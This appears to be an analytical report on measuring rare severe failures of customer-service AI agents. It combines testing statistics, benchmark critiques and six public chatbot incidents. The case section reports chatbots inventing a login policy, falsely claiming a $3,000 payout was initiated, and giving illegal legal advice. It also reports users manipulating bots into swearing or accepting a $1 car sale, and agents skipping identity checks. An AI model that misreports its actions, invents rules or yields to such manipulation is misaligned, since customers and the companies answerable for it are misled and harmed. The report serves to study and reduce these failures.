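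A test with 3 million different requests can still miss the kinds that lead to severe failures. Suppose 1% of a company's customers write about something the test leaves out, such as the account of a relative who has died. If the agent fails severely in one in 10,000 of these conversations, they alone add one severe failure per million conversations overall. A test with no severe failures on the other 99% would provide no information about them. Leaving out 1% of the traffic barely changes an ordinary pass rate, but it can make a bound of one in a million wrong by a factor of thousands.

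Drawing test requests from the company's own records only partly solves this problem. A tester cannot simply replay an old conversation, because the customer's second message was a reply to the old agent's first answer. If the new agent answers differently, another language model usually has to invent the rest of the customer's messages, and it may write more patiently or clearly than the real customer did. The records also go out of date as soon as the company launches a product or changes a policy.

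### The grader's own errors

Even a grader that correctly passes 99.9% of correct conversations raises about 3,000 false alarms in a test of 3 million. An agent that fails once in a million conversations produces about three real failures in the same test, so there are about 1,000 false alarms for each real failure. Counting the alarms does not reveal the three failures either, because chance alone typically shifts the total by about 55 from one test to the next.

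Reading the 3,000 flagged conversations at five minutes each takes 250 hours, which a company can afford.

If the grader misses some severe failures, the tester needs a larger sample. With a grader that catches only half of them, 3 million conversations with no detected severe failures support an upper bound of two in a million on the severe failure rate, and the tester needs 6 million such conversations to reach the target of one in a million. In general, the bound is 3/n divided by the share of severe failures that the grader catches, where n is the number of conversations tested.

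Measuring the share of severe failures that a grader misses is difficult. To show with 95% confidence that this share is at most 10%, a tester needs 29 known severe failures, and the grader has to catch them all. If one conversation in a million contains a severe failure, collecting 29 real ones takes about 29 million conversations. The tester can write fake failures instead, but people tend to write the ones they already have in mind, which the grader's instructions probably cover.

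### Ninety prompts, a hundred runs each

Broadwater's 2026 study shows how these problems affect a real test, although the failure rates it measured were much higher. It introduced accelerated prompt stress testing, a method modelled on hardware tests in which engineers use heat or vibration to make weak parts fail sooner. The method stresses a language model by repeating each prompt many times and, in some runs, raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's answers are. Broadwater chose five prompts from each of 18 risk categories, such as fraud and privacy violations. Each model answered each of the 90 prompts 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at a medium temperature and 20 times at a higher one.

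Raising a model's temperature setting did not reliably speed up the discovery of failures. In a calibration run with Gemma 3N E4B, it increased the failure rate from 5.5% to 7.6%. In the main comparison, it made little difference for three of the four models and lowered GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate from about 8% to 3%.

GPT-OSS-20B has about six times as many incidents under the broadest definition of failure as under the narrowest, mainly because 6.1% of its answers were incoherent. Gemma gave no incoherent answers, but 14.1% of its answers failed to refuse a harmful request clearly. The study counts evasive answers in this category even if they contain nothing harmful. A company testing a service agent would also have to decide what counts as a failure, for example whether a vague answer about a refund does.

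Broadwater's incident counts also assume that all 18 risk categories are equally common among users' queries, as they were in the test, which is unlikely in real traffic. The 9,000 answers per model are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they came from only 90 different prompts. If a model had passed them all, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.033% for independent trials, but at 3.3% for systematic failures. Broadwater acknowledges that answers may be correlated and that the uncertainty estimates may then be too optimistic.

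Broadwater found that the estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 runs per prompt, which is plausible for failure rates of several percent. But if a prompt fails once in a million runs, the estimate will almost certainly be zero after 50 runs and still zero after 5,000, so the tester learns very little from its stability.

The grader was GPT-4o mini, and Broadwater reviewed 100 of its labels by hand. Even if all 100 were right, the grader's error rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three. The grader labelled 1.3% of GPT-OSS-20B's answers as harmful, which is less than half that possible error rate.

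The results also contain an unexplained gap. With three runs per prompt, Gemma and GPT-OSS-20B got safety scores of 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. Applying the same scoring rule to the labels from 100 runs gives only about 0.88 and 0.92. Broadwater takes this gap as evidence that a few runs hide failures. More runs do reveal more prompts that fail at least once, but they cannot explain the lower average, because they make an average more precise without pushing it in one direction. Both tests used the same prompts at the same temperature, so something else must have differed, perhaps the grading.

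### Starting from prior evidence

An upper confidence bound uses only the test results. Bayesian statistics combines them with a prior, which describes how likely the company thought each failure rate was before the test. According to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, prior knowledge is especially valuable when the event has never occurred. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing that driverless cars need to a feasible amount.

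Take a company that is already fairly sure that its agent practically never fails severely, and call the probability it assigns to this θ. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, goes to agents that miss the target. The most cautious assumption is that such an agent fails only slightly more often than one in a million, because a worse one would be easier to catch. After n conversations without a failure, the company's confidence that the agent meets the target is

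θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n), with p equal to one in a million.

| Confidence before the test (θ) | Clean conversations needed to reach 95% |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.9 million |
| 80% | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 750,000 |
| 94% | 190,000 |

A company needs far fewer test conversations only if it was almost convinced before the test began. Going from 50% to 94% confidence would take about 2.75 million clean conversations, so the company needs equally strong evidence to justify starting at 94%. Managers' trust in the agent or a perfect score on a few hundred benchmark tasks is far weaker evidence than that.

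The exact wording of the prior also matters. Suppose the company is 90% sure only that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million. The true rate could then be exactly at that target or just above it, and no test can distinguish the two. In the worst case, the confidence therefore stays at 90% however many conversations succeed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of driverless cars, cautiously uses whichever prior fits the stated beliefs and gives the lowest confidence after the test, which is zero in one case in its proofs.

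A prior could be based on the agent's record in a similar setting. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much new testing such a record can replace when a driverless vehicle moves to new conditions. In its example, 1,000 scenarios without a failure in the old setting replace about 120 in the new one. The example assumes that the new setting is probably no more dangerous, since adverse scenarios make up 9% of it, compared with 14% of the old one. The ratio depends on the numbers chosen and may be quite different for a service agent. If it did apply, replacing 3 million test conversations would take 25 million failure-free conversations from the old setting, or 500 days of traffic at 50,000 a day. Someone would also need to have checked those conversations for severe failures.

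Restrictions in ordinary program code can provide stronger evidence than a sample of test conversations. If the refund tool can send money only to the card that paid for the order, the agent cannot pay a stranger, whatever the language model writes. A programmer can check this by reading the code and testing the tool directly, without millions of conversations. But the code restricts only what the agent does through the tool, so it does not stop the agent from promising a refund the company does not owe.

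## Case reports of support chatbots that ended in public or in court

An agent can cause a severe failure by telling a customer something false, even if it changes no records. Most of the best-known failures of support chatbots are of this kind. Six cases are publicly documented in enough detail to compare. They are good evidence of how such failures happen, but much weaker evidence of how often they happen.

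### Air Canada's bereavement fares

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes a chatbot that contradicted another page of the airline's website. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to the website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept such requests after the trip.

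Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 in total, applied for the reduced fare within a week and corresponded with the airline for months. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

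1. The company owed the customer a duty of care. Air Canada did, because it was providing a service to a consumer.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own web page contradicted the chatbot.
3. It made the statement negligently. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate.
4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
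5. The reliance caused a loss. Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full price.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never supplied a copy, so the tribunal did not decide whether such terms could have protected it. Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

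The decision does not say what technology the chatbot used, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, although people often cite the case as an error by generative AI. The Canadian law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that the chatbot may have picked prewritten answers by keyword, in which case its script was probably wrong or out of date. Every customer who asked the same question would then have received the same false answer, so the failure was probably systematic, although the decision mentions no other customers.

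### Cursor's login policy and a $3,000 promise in Utah

In April 2025, Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor made by Anysphere, began logging some users out when they switched devices. When these users wrote to customer support, they received an email from "Sam", an AI agent (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). The email described the logouts as expected behaviour under a new login policy that did not exist.

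Anysphere's co-founder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit. According to an extract from The Register in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, the real cause was apparently a software bug affecting slow connections. Truell said the developer who raised the issue had received a refund and that the company now labelled AI answers in its support emails.

Several users received the false explanation, so it was probably not a single chance failure. But the public reports do not show how many users asked about the logouts or how many got a correct answer. The bug also created a new kind of request, so even a very large random sample of emails from the months before the bug would probably have contained few or none like it.

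In the Utah case, Robert Brown had a home warranty from Choice Home Warranty, and his air conditioner was close to breaking down for good. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise that can't be kept?* quotes the online chat in which Brown asked for the maximum payout of $3,000 so that he could buy a new unit himself. The chatbot agreed, and he received later messages saying the payout had been initiated, but no money came.

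Brown says that when he phoned the company, an employee told him it had been using the AI for about a week and that the AI was "miscommunicating to people". The company refused to pay, then agreed to after KSL, a local television station, contacted it.

The employee's remark suggests that other customers also received wrong answers, but it comes only from Brown's account of the call, and the company never commented. The $3,000 may not have been a mistake. Brown says his contract allowed a cash payment instead of a repair or replacement, so a human employee could conceivably have agreed to the same sum.

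### New York's business chatbot

In autumn 2023, New York City launched a chatbot, running on Microsoft's AI service, to answer business owners' questions about city rules. The following March, reporters asked it ordinary questions and published the answers in The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024). The chatbot had told them that employers could take workers' tips and that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Quartz found on the city's website that refusing such tenants has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions.

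The reporters also repeated the voucher question, and such repetition is rare in published cases. After one reporter had received the correct answer, ten of The Markup's staff asked the same question and all got the wrong answer, according to the copy of the investigation on HackerNoon. If the runs were independent and the city did not change the chatbot between them, ten wrong answers in eleven runs put the failure probability of this conversation at 64% or more, with 95% confidence. That is close to a purely systematic failure. The head of a restaurant association also told The Markup that a business owner had alerted him to inaccurate answers.

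New York City left the chatbot online and added warnings not to use its answers as professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports this exchange and describes a panel discussion from earlier that March, where the city's commissioner for small businesses brought up the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government."

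Nearly two years later, city auditors still found inconsistent answers, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025). The chatbot first replied that it had no information on how a business should dispose of its trash, but gave a detailed answer when asked again. Small changes in wording, such as "nyc" instead of "NYC", also affected its answers. The same chatbot had one error that recurred almost every time and others that appeared only some of the time.

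Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced in January 2026 that he would shut the chatbot down to save money. He said it had cost around half a million dollars and was "functionally unusable". The city had taken it offline by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The half million does not include losses caused by the chatbot's errors. There is no public estimate of how many businesses followed its illegal advice, or of how much they or their workers and tenants lost.

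### Two chatbots that users provoked

In January 2024, a London musician called Ashley Beauchamp asked the chatbot of the delivery company DPD about a missing parcel. It could neither give him any information nor transfer him to a person, as Boyle (2024) reports in *DPD customer service chatbot swears and says company is ‘worst delivery firm’*. Beauchamp then got it to swear and to write a poem criticising DPD. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), the company blamed an error after a system update the day before and said it had immediately disabled the AI part of the chatbot. If DPD's own explanation is right, the failure may have been systematic from the update onwards, but the reports describe no reruns of the conversation that could test this.

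A month earlier, a user of the chatbot at a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, manipulated it into agreeing with anything he wrote. When he offered $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, the chatbot accepted and called this "a legally binding offer – no takesies backsies", according to Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing*. Another user got it to promise free cars to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and when a third asked for a luxury electric car, it recommended a Tesla. DailyAI's *Chevy dealer’s chatbot tricked into selling car for $1* (2023) reports that the dealer honoured none of the offers.

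Outsiders had little time to check these screenshots. The Autopian, a car website, tried the vendor's chatbots about a day after the first posts and found that they refused questions unrelated to cars. After such a change, only a company that kept the old version can find out how often that version failed.

### What a check of the final database would have missed

The table compares the six cases. Several entries are judgements based on incomplete accounts.

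| Case | Chance or systematic failure | Would a database check have caught it? | Number of similar conversations | Known cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air Canada | Probably systematic | No | Unknown | C$812.02 |
| Cursor | Probably systematic | No | Unknown | One refund; cancellations, number unknown |
| Utah home warranty | Unclear | Only if the correct outcome included a payout | Unknown | $3,000 |
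| New York City | Almost systematic on vouchers, variable on other questions | No | Over 2,200 questions in two months of 2025, on all topics | Unknown |
| DPD | Possibly systematic after an update | No | Unknown | AI part switched off |
| Chevrolet dealer | Unclear, after deliberate manipulation | No | Over 3,000 attempts at misuse in one weekend, across the vendor's clients | Chatbot removed, no cars sold |

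In the Air Canada, Cursor and New York cases, the customer asked a question that the chatbot should have answered without changing any record. A database check would therefore have passed these conversations despite the wrong answers. It would also have passed the $1 car conversation, unless the chatbot had been able to enter a sale.

Whether the Utah conversation would pass is less clear, because that depends on a decision about what Brown was owed, which he and the company disagreed about. If the correct outcome was no payout and the agent only wrote that it had started one, the database was right and the conversation would pass. If the correct outcome was a payout of $3,000, the missing payment would make it fail.

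τ-bench's other check, which searches the agent's replies for required information, might have caught some of these failures. DPD's chatbot would have failed a task that required it to give the parcel's location, but the check would not have detected its swearing. Air Canada's chatbot would have failed a task about refunds after travel if the correct answer contained a distinctive phrase to search for, but a tester would first have had to think of that task.

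None of the six reports describes an agent that sent money to the wrong person or cancelled the wrong booking. Most of these chatbots seem to have had little power to act, so the lack of such reports does not show that these errors are rare.

The documented payments are small. The largest possible cost, lost customers, is also the hardest to count. eWeek writes that some Cursor users threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and Goldman mentions reports of users who did. Neither gives a number, and Cursor did not respond to Goldman's request for comment.

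### Failures without a denominator

Case reports usually describe one failure but don't include the number of conversations in which it could have happened, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. If Air Canada's chatbot answered ten questions in 2022 about refunds after travel, one false answer would be a failure rate of 10%, but if it answered 10,000, the rate would be 0.01%.

The same counts can support very different failure rates. In July and August 2025, users asked New York's chatbot more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors divided 50 by 70 and found that 71% of the ratings were negative. The city office in charge divided by all responses instead and reported about 2.25%. Based on the ratings alone, the share of answers that left users dissatisfied could be anywhere from about 2.25%, if every user who left no rating was satisfied,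 to about 99%, if none of them were.

The office also claimed an accuracy above 95%. The auditors recalculated it using the number of questions asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August. In both figures, a wrong opening time counts the same as advice to break the law, so severe failures could be far rarer than errors overall.

In a statement that appears in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot vendor, Fullpath, counted more than 3,000 attempts to hack the chat over one weekend. It claimed that the chatbot had thwarted them all and never shared dealership data. By Fullpath's definition there were no failures, but press reports describe at least five embarrassing answers, including advice to buy a Ford and help with programming. If all five came from that weekend, the rate was about one in 600 attempts.

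Fullpath also claimed that its chatbots help tens of thousands of shoppers a day. At 30,000 a day, the same five answers would amount to one in 180,000 conversations over a month. That lower rate may describe what ordinary shoppers experience, but it is little help in predicting what happens during another weekend of pranks. If each attempt at misuse has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. People also copy what worked for others, so later attempts may succeed more often.

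Incident databases collect many cases but do not show how often chatbots fail. The AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville* lists the $1 offer as one incident with eight reports. The number of reports measures coverage, not how many customers received a bad answer. Even a database containing every published case would omit the conversations that went right and the failures that nobody published.

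Suppose that service agents worldwide handled a billion conversations over the period of these six cases, and that no other severe failures became public. Both assumptions are invented for the example, and the second is surely false. The failure rate would still depend on how many failures stayed private:

| Share of severe failures that become public | Severe failures in total | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
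| All | 6 | 1 in 167 million |
| 1 in 100 | 600 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,000 | 1 in 167,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 600,000 | 1 in 1,700 |

Six public cases fit every row equally well. To choose between the rows, someone would have to find severe failures without relying on publicity, for example by reading a random sample of conversations, and then check how many had become public.

### Who complains and what spreads

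The failures that become public are not a random sample. Moffatt kept a screenshot, argued with the airline for months and then brought a claim for C$880 without a lawyer. Many customers would have given up or accepted the coupon. Brown got his money only after he called a television reporter.

Companies can also keep cases out of the public record. McMillan advises businesses in disputes over chatbots to consider settling out of court, because a decision over C$812.02 had already made international news. If companies follow this advice, courts will publish fewer decisions about their agents, even if the agents fail just as often.

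Customers must also notice that something went wrong. Moffatt found out because the airline refused a refund that its chatbot had promised. If the chatbot had instead told a bereaved customer that Air Canada had no reduced fares, the customer would probably have paid full price and never learned of the error. Because such false refusals often go unnoticed, public cases probably overrepresent errors in the customer's favour. Cursor's invented restriction is an exception, which became public because many programmers compared their experiences on the same forums.

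Funny failures spread further than dull ones, even though the dull ones may cost customers more in total. For example, a chatbot that sells a car for $1 gets more attention than one that gives the wrong deadline for returning a kettle.

Details also change as a story spreads. ConsumerAffairs' *To err is human, also chatbotful* reports that the Utah consumer protection agency persuaded the warranty company to pay Brown. According to KSL, which handled the case, the agency did not investigate, and the company agreed to pay after KSL contacted it. The OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, states as fact that a software update caused the swearing, although that explanation came from DPD.

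Even the best-documented case has changed in this way. Rivers said the airline's argument implied that Air Canada's chatbot was a separate legal entity, but McMillan's article presents this as the airline's own argument. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (July 2026) discusses the case under a heading about AI hallucinations, which the decision never mentions. Its two examples, Air Canada and Cursor, date from 2022 and 2025. A few memorable cases can shape public perception for years, regardless of later events.

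### Were these one-in-a-million events?

The wrong answers from New York's chatbot are very unlikely to have been freak events that no reasonable test could have caught. If one answer in a million had been wrong at random, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row would have been one in 10^60. The questions, such as whether an employer may take tips and whether a shop must accept cash, were also among the first things a business owner might ask.

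The city could have found the voucher error with a small test. The chatbot's failure probability on that question was at least 64%, so asking it three times would have revealed the error at least 95% of the time. Asking a hundred common legal questions three times each would produce 300 conversations, which someone who knows the law could check in a few days. Outsiders did something similar without access to the system. Brick Underground's *We asked NYC’s chatbot our real estate questions* reports wrong answers to questions about renting and buying homes.

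Low traffic also counts against the one-in-a-million explanation. If people asked the chatbot about 1,100 questions a month in its first six months, as they did in the summer of 2025, it had answered about 6,600 by the time of the investigation. At a failure rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one severe failure by then would have been 0.7%. A warranty company whose agent had been running for a week would have needed a million conversations to expect one such failure, or about 143,000 a day, which is half of what Fin claims to resolve for all its clients.

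However, low traffic at one company is weaker evidence than a successful rerun, because thousands of companies use chatbots and reporters write about the ones that fail. Even if a severe failure in the first week is very unlikely at any one company, it may well happen at one of them. The ten repeated runs in New York avoid this problem because The Markup's staff made them after choosing the question.

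For the other cases, the evidence is less direct, but a plausible test exists for each. Air Canada could have asked its chatbot the questions that each policy page on its website answers and compared the replies with the page. If the chatbot used a script, one run per question would have been enough. Anysphere could not have foreseen the logout bug, but it could have asked its agent about problems that its documentation does not explain and checked whether the agent replied that it had no answer. DPD and Fullpath could have hired people to provoke their chatbots before the public did. These tests all cover more kinds of requests, whereas running the usual requests a million times would probably have missed the same faults.

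Systematic failures are more likely than chance failures to become public, so these cases do not show that most severe failures are this easy to find. Suppose that each affected customer has a 1% chance of making a failure public. A systematic failure that affects 1,000 customers will almost certainly become public. A chance failure that affects one customer has a 99% chance of staying private. Even if that customer does go public, a reporter who repeats the question will get the correct answer and may drop the story.

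## Weighting errors by legal and financial consequence

The documented payments in the six chatbot cases were small, but a similar error can cost another company far more. A pass rate gives every error the same weight, so a company has to multiply the rate of each kind of failure by its cost to find out which of two agents is cheaper to run.

### Expected loss

Adding up these products gives the expected loss. For N conversations:

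expected loss = N × (p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …)

Each p is the rate of one kind of failure, and the c next to it is the average cost of such a failure.

Take two invented agents. Agent A gets 5% of its conversations wrong, always in a way that costs the company $2, such as a second call to customer service. Agent B gets only 1% wrong in this way, but once in 100,000 conversations it also makes an error that costs $50,000. Over a million conversations, they compare as follows:

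| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass rate | 95% | 99% |
| pass^8, if all tasks are equally hard | 66% | 92% |
| Cost of ordinary failures | 50,000 × $2 = $100,000 | 10,000 × $2 = $20,000 |
| Cost of severe failures | none | 10 × $50,000 = $500,000 |
| Expected loss | $100,000 | $520,000 |

Agent B has a better pass rate and a better pass^8 than Agent A, but it costs more than five times as much. Which agent is cheaper depends on the cost assigned to each type of failure. B is cheaper if a severe failure costs less than $8,000. It is also cheaper if an ordinary failure costs more than $12.50, because A has 40,000 more of them. An ordinary failure could plausibly cost that much. If one wrong answer in 20 drives away a customer worth $250, the average wrong answer costs $12.50.

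Companies can measure some of these costs in simulations. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) had several models handle simulated complaints in five service industries and recorded how much goodwill compensation each offered. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5 for fairness to customers while offering 15.2% less compensation, so treating customers more fairly does not have to cost more.

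Severe failures are hard to measure with random tests. A test of 10,000 random conversations has a 90% chance of containing none of B's $50,000 errors. In that case, the tester would estimate B's expected loss at $20,000 per million conversations, when it is actually $520,000. B saves $80,000 per million conversations on ordinary failures compared with A. To show with 95% confidence that severe failures do not cancel this saving, a tester would need about 1.9 million conversations with no severe failures, even if the average cost of a severe failure were already known.

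### The Princeton reliability study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) scored service agents on both the frequency and severity of their errors. The Princeton team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general research tasks and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks left after faulty ones were removed.

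Each model attempted every task five times, with its randomness set to zero where the provider allowed this. The team also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made one in five tool calls fail. From the results it calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same.
- Robustness: whether accuracy holds up under rewording, new formats and tool failures.
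- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are.

Over 24 months of new releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on the research tasks. Most models handled failed tool calls well, but some did noticeably worse when a customer's request was reworded.

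For the safety metrics, GPT-4o checked each airline conversation for violations of four rules. The agent must not change anything without authorisation, must charge and refund the right amounts, must check the customer's identity, and must not let a customer persuade it to break company policy. In one of the study's examples, an agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteers a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so no harm results, but a thief who guessed a reference could change someone else's booking the same way.

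Compliance is the share of runs without a violation. GPT-4o also rated the severity of errors from 0 to 10, and the team converted the ratings into weights of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) and 1 (high). If a run contained several violations, only the worst counted. The harm score is 1 minus the average weight of the runs with a violation, so a higher score means milder violations. The two combine as follows:

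safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

The product in this formula is the violation rate times the average severity. It is an expected loss per conversation, with weights in place of dollars. Two results pages from the team's public leaderboard, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), show the range. They are Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku*, about a model from March 2024, and Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2*, about one from December 2025:

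| Model | Runs with a violation | Average weight of those runs | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64.1% | 0.70 | 0.551 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.1% | 0.625 | 0.968 |

The newer model broke rules far less often, but its violations were almost as serious on average. Rabanser and colleagues found that the most recent models had the lowest violation rates. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and high-severity violations were rare.

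They also write that most violations were of low to moderate severity. The harm scores on Princeton HAL's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* look less reassuring. The 13 agents listed there score between 0.25 and 0.50, which means average weights between 0.50 and 0.75. An average that high requires either medium violations throughout or a good share of high ones. The leaderboard may not match the data behind the published study, which could explain the difference.

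Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages only the other three groups. They do this because safety violations are a tail phenomenon. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still get a good average. They advise treating safety as a hard constraint, so that no gain in consistency can make up for a loss of safety.

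Averaging causes the same problem within the safety score. The top agent on the leaderboard has a safety score of 1.00 but a compliance of 0.99. If the score covers 26 tasks with five runs each, that agent committed one medium-weight violation in 130 runs. Its exact score would be 0.996, which rounds to 1.00. Even if an agent had no violations on 26 tasks, the upper bound on systematic violations would be 10.9%.

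### Can a scale of four to one represent real costs?

In the Princeton weights, one high-severity violation counts as much as four low-severity ones, but one severe failure by Agent B costs as much as 25,000 of its ordinary ones. If every $2 failure counts as low severity and every $50,000 failure as high, A gets a safety score of 0.9875 and B gets 0.9975. B therefore looks safer, although it costs five times as much as A. A would score higher only if one severe failure counted as more than 4,000 ordinary ones.

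The conversion from ratings to weights narrows the differences further. In the instructions to GPT-4o, ratings from 6 to 8 are high, with the exposure of personal data as an example, but the conversion gives these ratings medium weights. Exposing a customer's data therefore counts only twice as much as a wrong output, which is in the low range in the instructions. A false statement about the company's refund policy, like Air Canada's, fits none of the four rules well and might count as only a wrong output.

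The scale does suit its purpose of comparing models on a small number of tasks. No fixed set of prices would fit every company, and realistic prices would make a small test almost useless. In a test of 10,000 conversations, agent B would usually appear to cost 2 cents per conversation. About one test in ten would contain a severe failure, and B would then appear to cost $5 or more. Hardly any test of this size would give a figure close to the true cost of 52 cents.

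Aviation certification avoids this trade-off by setting a separate limit for each class of failure, from minor to catastrophic. According to Rabanser and colleagues, a catastrophic failure must be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. A company could set similar limits for its agent, such as one in 20 conversations for a $2 error and one in a million for a $50,000 error. It would then know which of these limits it had tested the agent against.

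Another approach is to set a separate error penalty for each request. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) does this for 15,000 questions, half of which a model should decline to answer because they lack information or rest on a false premise. Language models compared the questions four at a time and picked the one where an error would have the most serious consequences and the one where it would have the least serious. A statistical model converted these choices into a penalty L for each question. A correct answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and an unnecessary refusal loses 2.

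Qwen3.5 Plus, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 each answered about 61% of the answerable questions correctly, but their final scores were 0.76, 0.82 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. This does not prove that their errors differed in severity, because Gemini 3.5 Flash was also better at declining the unanswerable questions. Language models assigned the severity ratings, which are relative and not linked to financial losses.

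The more useful result for a service agent is a rule for when to answer. If the probability of a correct answer is p and an unnecessary refusal costs R, answering is worth p − (1 − p)L on average and refusing is worth −R. Answering is therefore better when

p ≥ (L − R) / (1 + L)

With R at 2, answering requires at least 67% confidence if an error loses 8 points. If an error loses 50,000 points, it requires 99.994%, or at most one error in about 16,700 answers. For a service agent, refusing to answer would mean passing the customer to a member of staff.

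Agents are poor at judging their own chances of success. Princeton HAL reports that GPT-5.2 stated higher confidence for an airline task it had completed than for one it had failed 57% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. A company should therefore decide in advance which kinds of requests go to staff, rather than rely on the agent's confidence.

### What makes one wrong answer expensive

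How much a wrong answer costs depends partly on the law that applies to it. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal awarded only the passenger's actual loss, interest and fees. An article on the legal website Mondaq describes several other grounds on which a company could be liable for its chatbot:

- Unfair or deceptive practices: the company misled consumers, whether or not the answer changed any contract.
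- Apparent authority: the customer could reasonably believe that the chatbot was allowed to make the promise.
- Waiver and estoppel: the company gave up a right, such as charging a fee, or let the customer rely on a promise and cannot now go back on it.
- Duties set by statute: the law required the company to do something when it received a certain message, and it did not.

A chatbot can breach this last kind of duty without stating anything false. For example, a bank customer might type "That transfer was not mine," and the chatbot might correctly explain how transfers work but not pass the message on. In the United States, Regulation E requires a bank to start an error investigation once it receives a qualifying notice, even an oral one. Whether a chat message qualifies depends on its content, the channel and what the bank has told its customers. A grader that looks only for false statements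 or wrong changes to the database would pass this conversation.

The rules differ for credit cards. Under Regulation Z, a customer generally has to send a written notice to a designated address within 60 days of the first statement that contains the error. A chat message may not count. If the chatbot says it has opened a dispute, the customer may miss the deadline and lose the protection. The cost of the chatbot's error would then depend on the size of the disputed charge.

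English courts would probably apply familiar grounds such as negligent misstatement and breach of contract, according to Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026). They would also ask whether the business took reasonable care. A company that can show it regularly tests its chatbot may therefore pay less for the same wrong answer, so testing can reduce the severity of failures as well as their rate.

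Some laws fix damages in advance, regardless of what the customer lost. The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act lets people claim $500 for each unlawful call or text message, and up to $1,500 if the company broke the law knowingly. A voice agent that calls 10,000 customers without the required consent could cost its owner $5 million to $15 million, even if every call was friendly and accurate.

PYMNTS reports that FINRA, which supervises US broker-dealers, told firms in its 2026 oversight report to develop procedures for AI agents that may act beyond what the user intended. A broker whose agent places an unwanted trade may have to answer to the regulator as well as to the customer.

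### One wrong line and thousands of customers

An error that costs little in one conversation can become severe when it is repeated. Suppose an airline's policy document wrongly promises a $600 refund after travel. Over 100 days, 40 customers a day ask about it, and a quarter of them buy a ticket because of the answer. The airline owes those 1,000 customers $600,000. The average cost per conversation is only $150, so a grader that rates conversations one by one would not rate any of them as severe.

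For such errors, the company should count faults instead of conversations. If a fault of this size enters the policy document once every five years, the expected loss is $120,000 a year. Counting faults also shows the value of early detection, since an airline that finds the wrong line after a week owes 70 customers a total of $42,000.

A shared cause can also multiply the legal consequences. According to Mondaq, a company that learns of a wrong answer may have to find out whether other users received it and compensate them for any harm. One persistent customer's complaint can therefore lead to payments to a thousand others who never complained. In the United States, lawyers can combine many similar claims into a class action, which makes it worthwhile to pursue claims that are too small to bring alone.

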